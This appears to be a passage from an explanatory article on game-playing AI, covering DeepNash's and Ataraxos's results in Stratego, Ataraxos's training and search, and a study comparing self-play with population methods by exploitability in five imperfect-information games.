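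The researchers found one exploitable weakness themselves. The network gave every legal move, even terrible ones, at least a tiny probability. If the chance of a serious mistake is 0.1% per move, an opponent who shuffles pieces back and forth for 100 turns will see at least one such mistake in nearly 10% of games. To prevent this, the researchers continued training with a rule that removed moves with a probability below 3% and rounded the remaining probabilities. They also filtered out remaining obvious mistakes during play.

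DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs, none of which it had played against in training. In April 2022, it played 50 ranked games against people on Gravon, an online games site, and won 42. This put it third in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings.

Those opponents may not have been the best available. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that most players had left Gravon by then, and that its final ranking for 2022 listed only 25 people. The players also did not know they faced a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and the losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met. Although Sokota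 and colleagues built a rival program, these results support their view that DeepNash was below the level of the best humans.

DeepNash's exploitability is unknown. Perolat and colleagues describe it as an approximate equilibrium player that resists attempts to exploit it, but also say that estimating a best response during training is intractable in Stratego. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reviews how 24 papers tested their methods, and lists only Stratego matches for the DeepNash paper. Convergence in small games is a reason to expect low exploitability in Stratego, but does not establish how low it is.

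### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos, a Stratego program much stronger than DeepNash, for less than $8,000. They estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million, based partly on a DeepNash developer's recollection of how long training took. Ataraxos trained on about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

Its training resembles a method called magnetic mirror descent, which at each step chooses the policy π that maximises

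average score − η · D(π, μ) − (1/s) · D(π, current policy).

D(π, μ) is the average of log(π(a)/μ(a)) over the moves that π makes, and it measures how far π is from μ. The middle term penalizes leaving the reference policy. The last term limits how much the policy can change in one step, and a smaller s means smaller steps.

Ataraxos uses a fixed reference for moving pieces, which picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece. To remove the bias, the researchers shrank the penalty during training, and they shrank the steps with it so that play would not start to cycle. The agent remained weak if they reduced the penalty too slowly. If they reduced it too quickly, the agent improved fast at first but soon became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

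Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before each move:

1. A separate network, trained on Ataraxos's own games, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces many times over.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays the game forward from these guesses, using its own policy for both sides, and averages the estimated results.
3. It uses these averages to make one more penalised update to its policy, for this decision only, and draws its move from the updated policy.

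The search assumes that the opponent arranges and moves pieces as Ataraxos would. Two penalties in the last step limit the damage if that assumption is wrong, and the more important one keeps the updated policy close to the trained network's. In the researchers' tests, the program was rated 2,095 without search and 2,218 with it, but the rating fell to 1,733 when they searched without this penalty. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search had overfitted to quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share.

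In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated Stratego player of all time. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and the games took place over three weeks, so he had time to prepare. He received $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games and lost two.

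A longer test used Barrage, a faster variant with eight pieces a side. Niemeijer first played 50 games against the network without search, winning 21, losing 26 and drawing three. He then played 50 against the version with search, which set up its pieces the same way. Despite what he had learned from the first 50 games, he did worse, winning 14, losing 31 and drawing five.

These matches were a better test for exploits than AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games, because a strong player knew he faced a fixed program and had a reason to look for its weaknesses. Ataraxos also varies its play, which makes a weakness harder to use twice. For example, it surrounds its Flag with Bombs about two thirds of the time, so an opponent cannot rely on either arrangement. But about a hundred games is far fewer than the adversary that beat KataGo played in training, and people had played KataGo for years without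 exploiting its weakness to rings. An opponent trained against a frozen copy of Ataraxos would be a much harder test. The researchers have published their code, and training is cheap enough for others to build a copy to attack.

Results against older programs are even less informative. DeepNash and Ataraxos both won at least 97% of their games against the same five programs, and DeepNash's win rates were slightly higher. Sokota and colleagues consider these programs useful only for a basic check. The team could not play Ataraxos against DeepNash because, according to DeepMind, DeepNash's code no longer worked.

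Self-play without a population has since succeeded in a faster game. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online real-time strategy game with hidden information, using a policy-gradient method and a reward based only on whether it won or lost. The evidence for its strength is again limited to match results. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and it ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder.

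### Five games with exact exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues compared self-play with population methods in games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. They suspected that ordinary policy-gradient methods were underrated because earlier researchers had used them only as weak, poorly tuned baselines.

Most previous comparisons used very small games. Leduc poker has only 936 situations in which a player must act, so an agent can visit each one many times. The new test games have between 6 million and 27 million:

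- In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns making higher claims about all four dice until one challenges the other.
- Phantom tic-tac-toe is tic-tac-toe in which neither player sees the other's moves. A player who tries to use an occupied square must choose another.
- Dark Hex hides moves in the same way. Each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a 3×3 board.
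- "Abrupt" versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and Dark Hex make a player who chooses an occupied space lose the turn.

The researchers tested seven methods. For each method in each game, they tried 50 combinations of settings three times each, then ran the best five ten more times each from new random starting points. This came to 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

| Method | Type | Exploitability compared with the other methods |
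|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent | Policy-gradient self-play | Lowest overall, with little difference among the three |
| DeepNash's algorithm | Self-play with a moving reference | Close to the lowest in a few cases, usually higher |
| Neural fictitious self-play | Fictitious play | Close to the lowest in a few cases, usually higher |
| PSRO | Double oracle | High in three games, with occasional success in Dark Hex |
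| ESCHER | Counterfactual regret minimisation | High in all five games |

Direct matches between the trained agents produced a similar ranking. PSRO occasionally succeeded in Dark Hex, possibly because the first player in that game, unusually, has a deterministic strategy that always wins. The agent therefore does not need to find the right mixture of strategies.

PPO and PPG are general-purpose algorithms, but the successful self-play versions added a bonus for keeping move probabilities spread out, which works much like a penalty for leaving a uniform reference policy. Performance depended heavily on the size of this bonus. The best average results came from values between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01. Earlier researchers who kept the defaults may therefore have concluded that self-play failed in these games when it only needed a larger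 bonus.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved self-play superior. Four of their five games are similar to one another. They tested the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play but none of the many later variants, such as Anytime PSRO or the version that rewards differences in play. In preliminary tests, all the methods were still improving after 10 million steps. A fixed budget of this size may also particularly disadvantage PSRO, because every new policy needs its own training run.

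The people who tuned the methods had a stake in the result. Four of them, including Sokota, the lead developer of magnetic mirror descent, also worked on Ataraxos. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that readers should scrutinise their tuning, and they have published the software and every run so that others can try to get better results from the losing methods.

Even the best agents fell short of equilibrium. To check their software, Rudolph and colleagues reproduced earlier results for magnetic mirror descent and obtained approximate exploitabilities of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. A win is worth 1 in both games. A version of counterfactual regret minimisation that stores every situation in a table and goes through the whole game on each pass reached about 0.001 or less in the same games.

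Part of this gap probably comes from situations that never came up in training. The two abrupt games have 23 million and 27 million situations, so an agent that trains for 10 million steps visits fewer than half of them. An exact best response can steer the game into any situation the agent missed. A penalty that keeps unusual moves in play should widen the range of situations in training, but training still cannot cover a game as large as Stratego.
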